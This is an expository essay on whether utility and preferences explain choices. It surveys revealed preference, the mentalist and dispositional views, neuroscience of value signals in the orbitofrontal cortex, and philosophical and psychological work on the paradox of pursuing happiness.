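If utility only records preferences, it matters whether preferences explain choices. In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to derive the theory of consumer demand from choices alone. He assumed only that someone who chooses one batch of goods over another does not also choose the second over the first. On a strict reading of this programme, a preference is just a pattern of choice, so citing the preference cannot explain the choice.

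In *Preferences*, Guala gives a counterexample to the strict reading. Tony prefers the restaurant Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he believes Vesuvio is closed, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent believes both are open and goes to Bella Napoli because he prefers it. They make the same choice with opposite preferences. An observer who knew their beliefs could tell them apart, but strict behaviourists wanted to do without psychological states such as beliefs.

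Hausman concludes that preferences are mental. He takes a preference to be a *total comparative evaluation*, in which the agent ranks one option above another in light of everything she considers relevant. Tony's evaluation favours Vesuvio even on a night when he eats elsewhere, and that evaluation and his belief together explain where he goes.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List also regard preferences as mental, but identify them by their role. In a passage that Guala quotes, they describe mental states as "states that play a certain role for an agent". On their view, beliefs represent the world and preferences motivate action. An urge that regularly moves someone to smoke could therefore count as a preference, whether or not it resembles an evaluation. Dietrich and List can likewise treat utilities as mental states if utilities play the role of desires in explaining what people do.

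Guala takes preferences to be *dispositions* to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs. Different mechanisms can produce the same preference, just as glass and biscuits are both fragile but break for different reasons. The shopper with the three apples has cyclic preferences. A committee of three would have the same cycle if they voted on each pair and one member cared only about price, one only about taste and one only about keeping quality. No member has cyclic preferences, so the psychology of an individual shopper cannot explain the committee's cycle. Guala compares preference to force in physics and fitness in biology, which are also abstract concepts with many different causes. On this view, preferences explain behaviour, and psychology explains the preferences of individual people.

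Thoma defends the economists' behavioural view for a different reason from Samuelson's. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021), an agent prefers a to b if she does choose a over b or would choose it if she faced both. The description of the options must fit what the agent believes. Tony's choice is then between an open restaurant and one he thinks is closed, so it doesn't show which he would choose if both were open. This reintroduces beliefs, as Guala says any workable version must. Thoma accepts that because the aim is to leave open what causes choices, not to deny that minds exist. People choose out of habit, impulse, obligation or calculation, and researchers have applied the same theory to rats and pigeons.

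Thoma and the mentalists disagree mainly about how detailed people's attitudes are. We explain why someone picks up a mug by saying that she wants coffee and believes the mug contains some. But the preferences in decision theory concern fully described options, such as having coffee in the morning, on a day when she is not running late, with enough left for her flatmate. Thoma finds it implausible that people have a separate attitude to each such option, even when they choose for good reasons. In Thoma's view, people's broader desires explain what they do, and a record of their choices helps an observer infer those desires.

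But a pure record of choices would be of little use to economists. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Rationality* that a person's consistent choices from one collection of menus imply nothing about what they will choose from a new one. To predict that, an economist has to assume that something about the person stays the same. Blume and Easley find that economists often praise the behavioural view but in practice explain markets by what buyers and sellers want and believe.

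On Thoma's view, both preference and utility summarise choices. For Hausman and Guala, preferences help to explain choices, while the utility function adds only a numerical description. Dietrich and List's view is the most compatible with utility explaining behaviour, but helping to explain what someone does is different from explaining why they prefer to do it.

### How preferences can guide a choice

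If preferences come first, it is unclear how expected utility theory could help anyone decide. A theorist finds an agent's utilities for outcomes by asking how she ranks gambles. Yet *Consequentialism and Preference Formation in Economics and Game Theory* (2006) observes that students tend to think the theory explains preferences between lotteries by preferences between outcomes. An agent who knows her utilities for $100 and $0 can calculate the utility of a coin toss that pays one or the other, and the calculation looks like the cause of her attitude to the gamble.

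The philosopher Martin Peterson argues in *Non-Bayesian Decision Theory* (2008) that the theorems apply to an agent who already has preferences over all the acts open to her. She therefore knows what she prefers to do and needs no advice. Telling her that she acts *as if* she were maximising expected utility gives her no reason for doing what she does.

The usual answer is that few people have a complete ranking, and that people can use their simple preferences to settle complicated ones. Suppose a woman travelling to a wedding cannot decide between the train and the car, but finds two simpler comparisons easier. She judges being an hour late exactly as good as a 90% chance of being on time and a 10% chance of missing the wedding, and being three hours late exactly as good as a 60% chance of being on time and a 40% chance of missing it. If being on time has utility 1 and missing the wedding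 has utility 0, then being an hour late has utility 0.9 and being three hours late has utility 0.6.

| | Utility | Probability by train | Probability by car |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| An hour late | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| Three hours late | 0.6 | 15% | 10% |
| Misses the wedding | 0 | 5% | 0% |
| Expected utility | | 0.86 | 0.89 |

According to the theory, she should choose the car, which she did not prefer before doing the sum. For this preference, the calculation of utility came first. But the numbers only summarise her two earlier answers, so Luce and Raiffa's warning still applies to those answers. It would be wrong to say that she minds being three hours late because its utility is 0.6.

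The example also shows the students' mistake. She could not have derived her preferences between gambles from her ranking of the four outcomes alone, because she needed some of those preferences to derive the others.

This advice depends on independence, which allows her to replace "three hours late" with the gamble she finds equally good, so someone with Allais's preferences has no reason to follow it. It also doesn't settle how she should answer the simple questions. If she still prefers the train after doing the sum, the theory implies only that her preferences conflict. She might change her mind about the train, or decide that she had exaggerated how much she minds being an hour late. Similarly, logic can show that someone's beliefs are inconsistent without showing which one to give up.

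Sugden (1991) distinguishes two views of rational-choice theory, one that it tells us how we ought to choose and the other that it merely describes patterns in choices. Peterson's problem arises only for the first. On the second, the woman need not do the sum, provided that her choices fit it.

### Neurons that respond to value

A choice can fit a formula that played no part in producing it. Milton Friedman compared economic agents to a skilled billiards player, who makes shots as if he knew geometry, whether or not he does. Most economists therefore leave open whether anything in the brain corresponds to utility, but neuroscientists have looked for such a quantity. If the brain computes a value for each option and those values determine the choice, a quantity inside the agent explains at least some preferences.

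In the best-known experiment, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) had two monkeys choose between two juices offered in varying amounts. They recorded from 931 neurons in the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes.

Researchers in such an experiment first find out how the animal trades one juice for the other. Suppose a monkey chooses one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple juice when offered both. The researchers then count a drop of grape as worth three drops of apple, so two drops of grape have the same value as six of apple. They can now check whether a neuron's activity follows these values or something else, such as the number of drops.

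Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*, describes the three types of neuron that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found:

- *Offer value* neurons responded to the value of one of the juices on offer.
- *Chosen value* neurons responded to the value of whatever the monkey chose. In the example, such a neuron would respond equally to two drops of grape and six drops of apple.
- *Chosen juice* neurons responded to which juice the monkey chose, whatever the amount.

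The responses did not depend on where the juices appeared or which movement the monkey had to make. In an earlier study, Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher (1999) found neurons in another region whose activity varied with the size and probability of a reward, but only for particular eye movements. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad concluded that monkeys choose between goods, not between actions.

Even here, according to *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, the standard method is to infer values from choices and then use those values to interpret the neurons. People can discover an effect before its cause, as in the example of the doctor's thermometer, but recordings alone cannot establish that the neurons cause the choices.

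Experiments that interfere with the neurons provide better evidence. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation of the region disrupted monkeys' comparison of values without changing the values of the offers. Other stimulation experiments have linked the offer value neurons themselves to choices. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) used light to inactivate a corresponding region in mice. The mice's choices became more variable, and the rate at which they traded one juice for another changed erratically.

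According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, these offer value neurons become less sensitive when the range of values on offer gets wider, so their activity is not a utility on a fixed scale. If the largest offer of grape juice doubles from three drops to six, with the smallest still at zero, each drop changes a neuron's activity by half as much. If the brain only compared levels of activity, grape juice would then lose half its value relative to apple juice. The monkeys' preferences did not change when the range did, so the brain must correct for the change in sensitivity somewhere.

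Like a utility function, then, the neural signal can be rescaled without changing the preferences that go with it. The signal is clearly real, though, so having more than one numerical scale for it is no evidence that the brain lacks a value signal.

### The case against a common currency

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally chooses by comparing values on a single cardinal scale, a "common currency" for food, water, money and time. They accept that the brain can compute such values when it has to.

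Their main objection to the recordings is that many other things vary with value. A monkey may pay more attention to a large offer, or move towards it more vigorously, and a neuron that responds to attention or vigour would look like a value neuron. Experimenters also can't measure value independently. A person may choose an apple because they have just eaten an orange, or because they looked at the apple for longer. If we let the apple's value change with every such influence, we can explain any choice by value, but the explanation adds nothing to a list of the influences.

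Different ways of asking about value also give inconsistent answers. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic inferred that people construct many preferences when asked for them, instead of looking up values they already have. If so, the woman travelling to the wedding might also answer differently depending on how she was asked.

Hayden and Niv add that simple rules can predict choices without any values. One is the *priority heuristic*, in which a person compares gambles on one feature and moves to the next only if the first does not settle the choice. It accounts for Allais's preferences and for some intransitive ones. The wine drinker follows a similar procedure.

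Whether a utility function represents someone's choices and whether their brain computes values are separate questions. In a shop with finitely many bundles, the drinker has a utility function but may never compute a value, so finding a utility function for someone's choices is no evidence of value neurons. A brain with value neurons might compute values so noisily that its choices formed cycles, which no utility function can represent, so finding value neurons does not show that the person's choices satisfy the axioms.

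As an alternative, Hayden and Niv propose that animals learn directly which action to take in which situation. An animal that gets more juice than usual after looking left could become more likely to look left again. It would only need to register that the result was better than the alternatives there, without assigning juice a value that it could compare with the value of food or rest.

In the stimulation experiments, disturbing the region changed what animals chose, which weakens the objection that value signals merely accompany choices. This does not fully answer Hayden and Niv, because stimulation could also change attention or a learned policy. It is harder to explain in that way why stimulation can disrupt the comparison between offers without changing their values. But that finding comes from choices between juices, and it does not show that the same cells encode the value of everything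 else.

Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex has less consistent effects. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes conflicting results from experiments that destroyed or inactivated it, and lists several other regions with value signals. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, stress that animals can make simple choices without it if they have directly experienced what the options are worth. They favour the hypothesis that the orbitofrontal cortex represents how a task is structured, which helps an animal predict outcomes, including their value.

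Support for a common currency in humans comes mainly from brain imaging. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a review that questions whether there is such a currency, cites evidence that activity in one frontal area follows the rate at which people exchange money for a look at attractive faces. Similar areas respond to the pleasantness of smells and tastes and the beauty of landscapes. Petracca cautions that the human and monkey areas do not correspond closely, so the human images and monkey recordings may not reflect the same mechanism.

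The value hypothesis still has strong support. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, a computational model published in February 2026, builds on the three types of neuron in monkeys and the stimulation results. It adds that the neurons respond to an option in the same way whatever the alternative is. This would help to explain why choices are transitive, because each option would keep the same value in every comparison. The paper leaves open how the orbitofrontal cortex and neighbouring areas divide the work.

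It is therefore reasonable to think that a value signal helps to produce a monkey's preference between two juices. But most of the evidence concerns quick choices between two goods that the animal can taste within seconds. Petracca notes that people outside the laboratory often have to search for their options, and may handle a bottle or ask for a sip before they know what they want. Such a buyer may form the preference and the value together.

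## Whether a person can aim at utility

A shopper who cannot decide between two bottles of wine might resolve to buy the one with more utility. If utility is an index of preference, this won't help, because the bottles have no utilities until the shopper has ranked them. The shopper could aim at utility in the older sense of pleasure or happiness. But philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century that people who aim only at their own happiness are unlikely to find it, and psychologists have recently tested related claims.

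### An index adds no goal

Suppose a woman who prefers a walk to a film also resolves to maximise her utility. She still goes for a walk, and doing so necessarily maximises her utility, because the walk's higher utility only represents her preference for it. She has therefore resolved only to do what she already prefers.

Aiming at utility might have more content as a policy for someone whose ends compete for time and money. She could work out which set of ends she can best achieve together, and drop those that take too much of either. In *Rationality and the structure of the self*, the philosopher Adrian Piper (2013) denies that rationality could always require this policy. She argues in the chapter *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* that the principle "If a rational agent acts, she maximizes utility" is empty on one reading and inconsistent on the other.

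The principle of maximising utility is empty if everything an agent does counts as maximising. Piper describes a man, Sylvester, who acts on his deepest impulses, although they have no place in the set of ends that would maximise his utility, and who accepts the unhappiness that follows. She thinks he may be rational. If choosing self-expression were enough to show that it had the most utility for him, no action could fail to maximise utility, and the principle would rule nothing out. Piper makes the same complaint about *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's proposal that people look for an option that is good enough. Simon lets the standard fall whenever the search fails, so his agent could hardly ever be disappointed.

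Suppose instead that an agent can fail to maximise, and that rationality always requires her to try. Piper finds three difficulties.

1. The agent may give up any other end for the sake of maximising, but may never give up maximising for the sake of another end.
2. Nobody can give her a reason to adopt this end. Piper points out that telling her it would maximise her utility is redundant, and on this theory of rationality there are no other reasons.
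3. She cannot rank it above her other ends either. Ranking it first means judging that it costs her less than the alternatives would, and she can make that comparison only if she could do without it. The principle does not allow her to do without it.

A rational agent therefore cannot deliberately adopt maximising utility as her supreme end. Piper accepts that people sometimes try to maximise utility in all their projects. They can do so consistently if they treat maximising as one end among others and have an independent reason for it. The investor who buys the fund with the highest score has such a reason, because she wants money for her retirement. Piper also allows observers to use maximisation as a standard for judging other people's actions.

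Some economists deny that maximising utility is an end. They could say that it describes how a rational person handles her ends, just as someone can reason validly without having validity as a goal. This would avoid the inconsistency, but they would have to concede that utility in this sense is not something to aim at.

### Butler's stone

Satisfaction is a more promising goal, since a person can get what she wants and fail to enjoy it. In classical utility theory, all other ends are means to happiness. Piper notes that this is a claim about people's intentions as well as what makes them happy. Even if close friendships always come with happiness, someone who keeps up her friendships only because they make her happy is using them as a means.

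The English clergyman Joseph Butler argued in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726) that nobody could live for their own happiness alone, because a person with no other desires would have nothing to be happy about. People enjoy food because they have an appetite for it. Without such appetites, he wrote, they would get no enjoyment "from eating food more than from swallowing a stone".

Tilley (2018), in *Butler’s Stone*, examines the argument as an objection to the view that people desire nothing for its own sake except their own pleasure. Put that way, it has one premise and one conclusion:

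- Some things give us pleasure only because we already wanted them.
- So we sometimes want things themselves, and not merely the pleasure they bring.

The philosopher Elliott Sober objects that the conclusion does not follow. Pleasure in a meal may depend on an earlier desire for the meal, but that desire may depend on an even earlier expectation of pleasure. The person could then have wanted the meal only for the pleasure.

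The Scottish judge Lord Kames had tried to close this gap in 1751. If a good deed will please me only if I want to do it, he reasoned, I cannot expect any pleasure from it until I want to do it. Tilley finds this unsound. Someone who has just had lunch can expect to enjoy dinner without being hungry yet, because she knows she will be hungry by then.

Butler's premise is also true of only some pleasures. As Tilley notes, people enjoy a cool breeze or a colourful sunset without having wanted one first. A person who desired only her own pleasure could still enjoy these.

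Tilley thinks the argument nevertheless blocks a tempting inference from the fact that people usually enjoy getting what they want to the view that they desire only pleasure for its own sake. They may enjoy getting something because they wanted it, rather than having wanted it for the enjoyment. The argument also raises a problem for anyone who tries to live by the desire for happiness alone, since many of the pleasures she hopes for depend on desires she does not have.

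### States that cannot be willed

Elster generalises the problem. In *States that are Essentially by-products* (1981), he describes essential by-products, which are states that can come about only through actions aimed at something else, because trying to bring them about prevents them. A walker who goes out for the view and gets fitter has gained only an ordinary by-product, because she could have gone out to get fit.

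Elster regards a plan as consistent only if someone could carry it out while holding it. One of his examples of an inconsistent plan is the plan to be spontaneous, because an action that carries it out is not spontaneous. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, adds Elster's cases of willing oneself to be natural, to believe something, or to have no will. He points out that each involves a single desire that contradicts itself, whereas most inner conflicts are between two desires.

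Elster warns against two mistakes about states that are essentially by-products. The *moral* fallacy is to try to bring about such a state because it is good. The *intellectual* fallacy is to explain the state by saying that someone tried to bring it about, when its presence is a sign that nobody did. If happiness were an essential by-product, it would be a mistake to infer from someone's happiness that she had planned her life to maximise it.

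But happiness is not clearly an essential by-product. A person can go to a concert to enjoy herself, and then enjoy herself. Happiness would be an essential by-product only if trying to get it made it impossible, not just less likely. Elster's test better fits Butler's extreme case, in which someone wants happiness and nothing else.

### Computing a value that depends on itself

In *The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory*, Kusser and Spohn (1992) restate Butler's argument as a problem about calculating expected utility. The problem affects anyone who cares about her own future feelings, whether or not she also cares about other things.

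Suppose a woman is considering a climbing course. She has no interest in climbing for its own sake and would take the course only for the satisfaction. Being satisfied is worth 10 to her, and not being satisfied is worth 0. If the chance of satisfaction is 0.6, the course is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

This calculation assumes that the chance does not depend on how much she values the course. Kusser and Spohn think it often does. Two men watch the same touchdown, and one is thrilled while the other gets nervous, because they want different teams to win. A woman is miserable when she becomes pregnant, but two years later she is happy to be pregnant again, because now she wants a baby. In each case an earlier desire helps determine how satisfying the event is.

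The climber therefore needs to know the chance of satisfaction *given* that she values the course at some number x. The only values she can consistently hold are those for which

x = 10 × (chance of satisfaction if she takes the course and values it at x).

If she also valued climbing for its own sake, we would add that value to the right side of the equation. The unknown x appears on both sides, so she has to know the value of the course before she can work it out.

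| Chance of satisfaction | Values that confirm themselves |
|---|---|
| 0.6, whatever x is | 6 |
| 0.9 if x is 5 or more, otherwise 0.1 | 9 and 1 |
| 0.1 if x is 5 or more, otherwise 0.9 | none |
| falls steadily from 0.9 at x = 0 to 0.1 at x = 10 | 5 |

In the second row, the course is more likely to satisfy her the more she values it. If she values it at 9, the chance of satisfaction is 0.9, so it is worth 9. If she values it at 1, the chance is 0.1, so it is worth 1. Suppose an evening at home is worth 4. She should take the course if she values it at 9 and stay at home if she values it at 1. She would be right either way, so the calculation can't determine which value she should have.

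In the third row, wanting the course spoils it, as when someone pursues an aim so grimly that she cannot enjoy achieving it. Any value of 5 or more implies that the course is worth only 1, and any value below 5 implies that it is worth 9, so no value matches the worth it implies.

The last row shows that the lack of a solution is due to the sudden change at 5. If the chance varies smoothly with x, there is always some x that equals the worth calculated from it. The calculated worth always lies between 0 and 10, so as x rises from 0 to 10, it must equal the calculated worth somewhere.

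Most decisions are not circular in this way. How much a commuter wants to catch a train affects whether he catches it, but only through what he does. Once we know that he left home at eight and ran, his desire makes no further difference to his chance of catching it. Her desire to climb is different because it can affect her satisfaction directly, even when we hold fixed that she takes the course.

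### Attempts to avoid the circle

The climber might try to average over her uncertainty about her own values. In the second row, suppose she thinks it equally likely that she values the course at 9 or at 1. The average chance of satisfaction is then 0.5, so the course is worth 5. But now she knows that she values it at 5, which contradicts her starting belief. Kusser and Spohn call this idea self-defeating.

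They also reject two definitions that would remove the gap between utility and satisfaction. One defines the utility of the course as the satisfaction the climber expects from it. This leaves out her desires, and it is also circular in another way. Her expectation can affect how satisfied she will be, so she would have to know what she does expect in order to know what to expect. The other defines satisfaction as getting what one wants, but people often get what they wanted and are not satisfied.

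Another objection is that people sensibly say they want something because they enjoy it, so they cannot also enjoy it because they want it. Kusser and Spohn reply that "because" has two meanings here. The desire is one *cause* of the enjoyment, and the enjoyment is a *reason* for the desire. Both can be true, but a reason of this kind does not let the person calculate how strong the desire should be.

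Kusser and Spohn offer a partial solution. Where several values confirm themselves, the climber could adopt the highest, since it promises the most satisfaction, and so value the course at 9. But they doubt that anyone could deliberate in this way. Someone who has never climbed has little idea how satisfying it would be, and even less idea how satisfying it would be if she really wanted to do it. Nor can she decide to want it that much, even if she calculates that she should.

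Kusser and Spohn propose using the equation to assess desires a person already has. Her desires are in equilibrium when they match the satisfaction they lead her to expect. If she learns that something no longer satisfies her, as when the thrill of rock 'n' roll fades, she has a reason to change, either by coming to want it less or by learning to get more out of it. She cannot work out from the equation where to look for a new equilibrium, and Kusser and Spohn think people have to keep searching because what satisfies them keeps changing.

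The size of the problem depends on how strongly desire affects satisfaction. Someone who orders an unfamiliar dish may like it about as much whether she was eager or merely curious, and Kusser and Spohn agree that ordinary calculation works if her desire makes no difference to the taste. Even where desire matters, there can be just one self-confirming value. This is true in the climber's case if the chance of satisfaction varies smoothly and never rises by as much as 0.1 for each extra point of value. She faces a choice between self-confirming values only if the effect of enthusiasm is at least that large.

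### Pursuing happiness indirectly

Henry Sidgwick, who thought hedonism could be a rational way to live, answered Butler in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He agreed that a desire for pleasure defeats itself if it is too dominant, and called this the fundamental paradox of hedonism. He concluded that a sensible hedonist will often put pleasure out of mind and become absorbed in other things. Pleasure can still be her reason for having those interests.

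Peter Railton developed a similar idea in 1984. His *sophisticated* hedonist aims to lead a happy life but does not decide everything by calculating happiness. She may love her friends for their own sake, as long as she would change how she lives if it stopped being compatible with a happy life. Railton compares her to a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. The player still wants to win, but he takes a coach's advice to concentrate on the play itself, and he wins more often.

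Indirect pursuit passes Elster's test if the person can hold the long-term plan without constantly thinking about it. It also partly answers Kusser and Spohn's worry that nobody can adopt a desire at will. The climber cannot decide to love climbing, but she can go climbing with enthusiastic friends and see whether she comes to love it. She still has to guess which interests she will come to like.

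### Whether the paradox counts against hedonism

Even if nobody should aim directly at pleasure, pleasure might be the only thing worth having. Dietz (2021), in *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, argues that the paradox is nevertheless a problem for this view. He identifies four claims that cannot all be true:

- Pleasure is the only thing desirable for its own sake.
- Rational people do not desire something for its own sake if they believe it is not desirable for its own sake.
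- Rational people who desire only pleasure for its own sake will be significantly prevented from getting it.
- Other things being equal, we should reject a theory of what is desirable if rational people who believed it would be significantly prevented from getting those things.

The first two claims imply that a rational person who believed the truth about value would desire only pleasure for its own sake. The third implies that having only this desire would stop her from getting much pleasure. The fourth implies that we should then reject the first claim.

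The paradox also affects people who are not egoists. Dietz considers a hedonist who desires other people's pleasure as well as her own. If enjoying pizza or hiking depends on wanting them for their own sake, she cannot enjoy them, though she can enjoy seeing other people happy. But if everyone were like her, nobody would have any pleasure for the others to be pleased about.

A similar difficulty affects the theory that well-being consists in getting what one wants. Someone who wanted only to have her desires satisfied would have no other desire to satisfy. Utility as an index of preference faces the same difficulty, since a person whose only aim was to satisfy her preferences would need some other preference first. Dietz argues that some sophisticated versions of this theory of well-being escape the objection.

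A hedonist can reject any of the last three claims. Railton rejects the second by explaining how someone could believe that only pleasure matters and still care about friends for their own sake. The third relies on Butler's link between pleasure and desire. Dietz notes that some philosophers still defend an account of pleasure based on desire, though it has serious rivals. If people can enjoy a breeze without first wanting it, the hedonist loses only some pleasures.

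The fourth claim seems the most doubtful. Sleep is good for an insomniac, even if thinking about how good it is keeps her awake. Derek Parfit and R. M. Hare similarly argued that a theory can be correct even if trying to follow it would be a bad idea. Dietz replies that we can reasonably expect an ethical theory to offer advice that helps rational people lead better lives. It is reasonable to expect that of advice, but a theory of what is good for people does not also have to be advice about what to think about.

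### Music and New Year's Eve

Experiments can test whether trying to be happy makes people less happy. John Stuart Mill reported the effect from his own depression: "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so." *The pursuit and assessment of happiness can be self-defeating* (Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein, 2003) suggests several reasons for it. People may have false beliefs about what will make them happy. They may start to treat a concert as a means to happiness and lose interest in the music. Or they may keep checking how happy they are, which distracts them and invites disappointment.

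In their laboratory experiment, people listened to Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, whose discords make it neither plainly pleasant nor unpleasant. One group only listened. A second group tried to feel as happy as possible, a third continually recorded its happiness on a sliding scale, and a fourth did both. Everyone rated their happiness and mood before and after the music, and adjusted a drawing of a face to show how happy they felt.

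Monitoring lowered happiness on both the numerical scale and the face measure. Trying to be happy mainly lowered reported mood. Schooler and colleagues call these results preliminary and say monitoring may only have made people more accurate about how they felt. Those who simply listened may have assumed that music must have cheered them up.

In the last week of 1999, the same researchers asked 475 people how much they expected to enjoy New Year's Eve, and later asked how much they had enjoyed it. The evening disappointed 83% of them. On a ten-point scale, enjoyment fell short of expectations by an average of 2.43 points among those who planned a large party, 1.57 among those who planned a small one, and 0.9 among those who planned no celebration.

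This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who expect more are more disappointed by an equally enjoyable evening. The analysis subtracted expected enjoyment from actual enjoyment. Among people who planned to spend similar amounts of time and money, this difference was 0.82 points lower for each extra point of expected enjoyment. Actual enjoyment was therefore 0.18 points higher, so people with higher expectations were more disappointed but had a slightly better evening.

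The result for preparation time is more relevant. Among people with similar expectations and spending plans, those who expected to spend more time preparing enjoyed the evening less. Planned spending had no significant effect. But nobody assigned people to plan large or small parties, so other differences between the people could explain the pattern.

### Disappointment with one's own feelings

Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011), in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?*, proposed a more specific explanation. People who set a high standard for happiness may be disappointed with how happy they feel, and that disappointment itself makes them less happy. By contrast, a student's disappointment with her marks does not lower them. The effect should occur mostly when things are going well, because people then have no bad event to blame for how they feel. Someone who feels sad after a friend's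 accident can blame the accident, but someone who feels flat at their own birthday party has nothing similar to blame.

Their first study involved 59 women from the Denver area. Each rated seven statements about the importance of happiness and described the stressful events in her life over the past 18 months. Among women with little stress, those who valued happiness more had less positive moods, lower life satisfaction and psychological well-being, and more symptoms of depression. There was no such link among women with a lot of stress.

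The second study was an experiment with 69 women. Some read a fake newspaper article that said happier people are more successful, healthy and popular. The others read a version that said the same of people who make accurate judgments. Each woman then watched a two-minute film clip, either a happy one of a figure skater's victory or a sad one. The article on happiness made women respond less positively to the happy clip but not to the sad one, and disappointment with their own feelings accounted for the difference.

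This design improves on the music experiment. People told to make themselves happy may guess what the researchers expect, so Mauss and colleagues presented their experiment as a study of television and added an indirect measure of mood. But the four groups had only about 17 women each. The article also praised people who could *make themselves* happy, so it may have made readers worry about falling short as well as value happiness more.

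### Wanting happiness and worrying about it

Later research separates these two effects. Zerwas and Ford (2021) observe that many people pursue happiness successfully, which is hard to explain if the goal itself is harmful. They distinguish *aspiring* to happiness (regarding it as a very important goal) from *concern* about happiness (judging how happy one is and being troubled by the result).

In *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* (2024), Zerwas, Ford and colleagues tested the distinction with 1,815 people in five samples. They found that the seven statements in the 2011 questionnaire mixed the two attitudes. "Feeling happy is extremely important to me" measures aspiration, while "I am concerned about my happiness even when I feel happy" measures concern. They dropped a third statement, "I would like to be happier than I generally am", since people may agree with it simply because they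 are unhappy. That statement could have produced part of the earlier link between valuing happiness and low well-being.

They then compared both attitudes with well-being in three of the samples. The table gives average correlations, where −1 is a perfect negative relationship and 0 is no relationship.

| | Well-being at the time | Well-being six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about happiness | −0.44 | −0.45 |
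| Aspiring to happiness | −0.05 | −0.10 |

Among people with the same level of concern, those who aspired more to happiness had higher well-being. Most of the links between concern and low well-being remained when Zerwas and colleagues controlled for a general tendency to worry.

In one sample, 159 women recorded in a diary how they reacted to the best event of each day for eight days. Women who were more concerned about happiness felt worse about their feelings during these events, and this partly explained their lower well-being six months later. The order of the measurements fits Mauss and colleagues' explanation. But the researchers neither manipulated concern about happiness nor tracked changes in well-being, so unhappiness may also cause the concern.

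Results from the older questionnaire vary between groups. *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness* reports that Spanish women who valued happiness more had more negative feelings, but finds no overall link with the other two measures of well-being. *Do people who highly value happiness tend to ruminate?* describes a study in which valuing happiness went with lower well-being among American students but higher well-being among students in Japan and Taiwan. The proposed explanation is that East Asian students associate happiness more with other people, so those who value it spend more time on friends and helping others.

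The way people pursue happiness matters too. Some people habitually plan their days around activities they are likely to enjoy, which psychologists call *prioritising positivity*. *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*, a replication study, concludes that this habit is a good way to pursue happiness. One statement used to measure the habit is "I structure my day to maximize my happiness", so these people do aim at happiness. Like Sidgwick's hedonist, though, they can aim at it while planning the day and then attend to the activities themselves.

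None of these studies includes anyone like Butler's hedonist, who wants nothing except happiness. The closest are people who agree with a statement on the aspiration scale that they value things in life only insofar as those things affect their personal happiness. The scale as a whole had no reliable link with low well-being. But even people who agree with that statement get hungry and miss their friends, so they have the other desires that Butler thought happiness requires.
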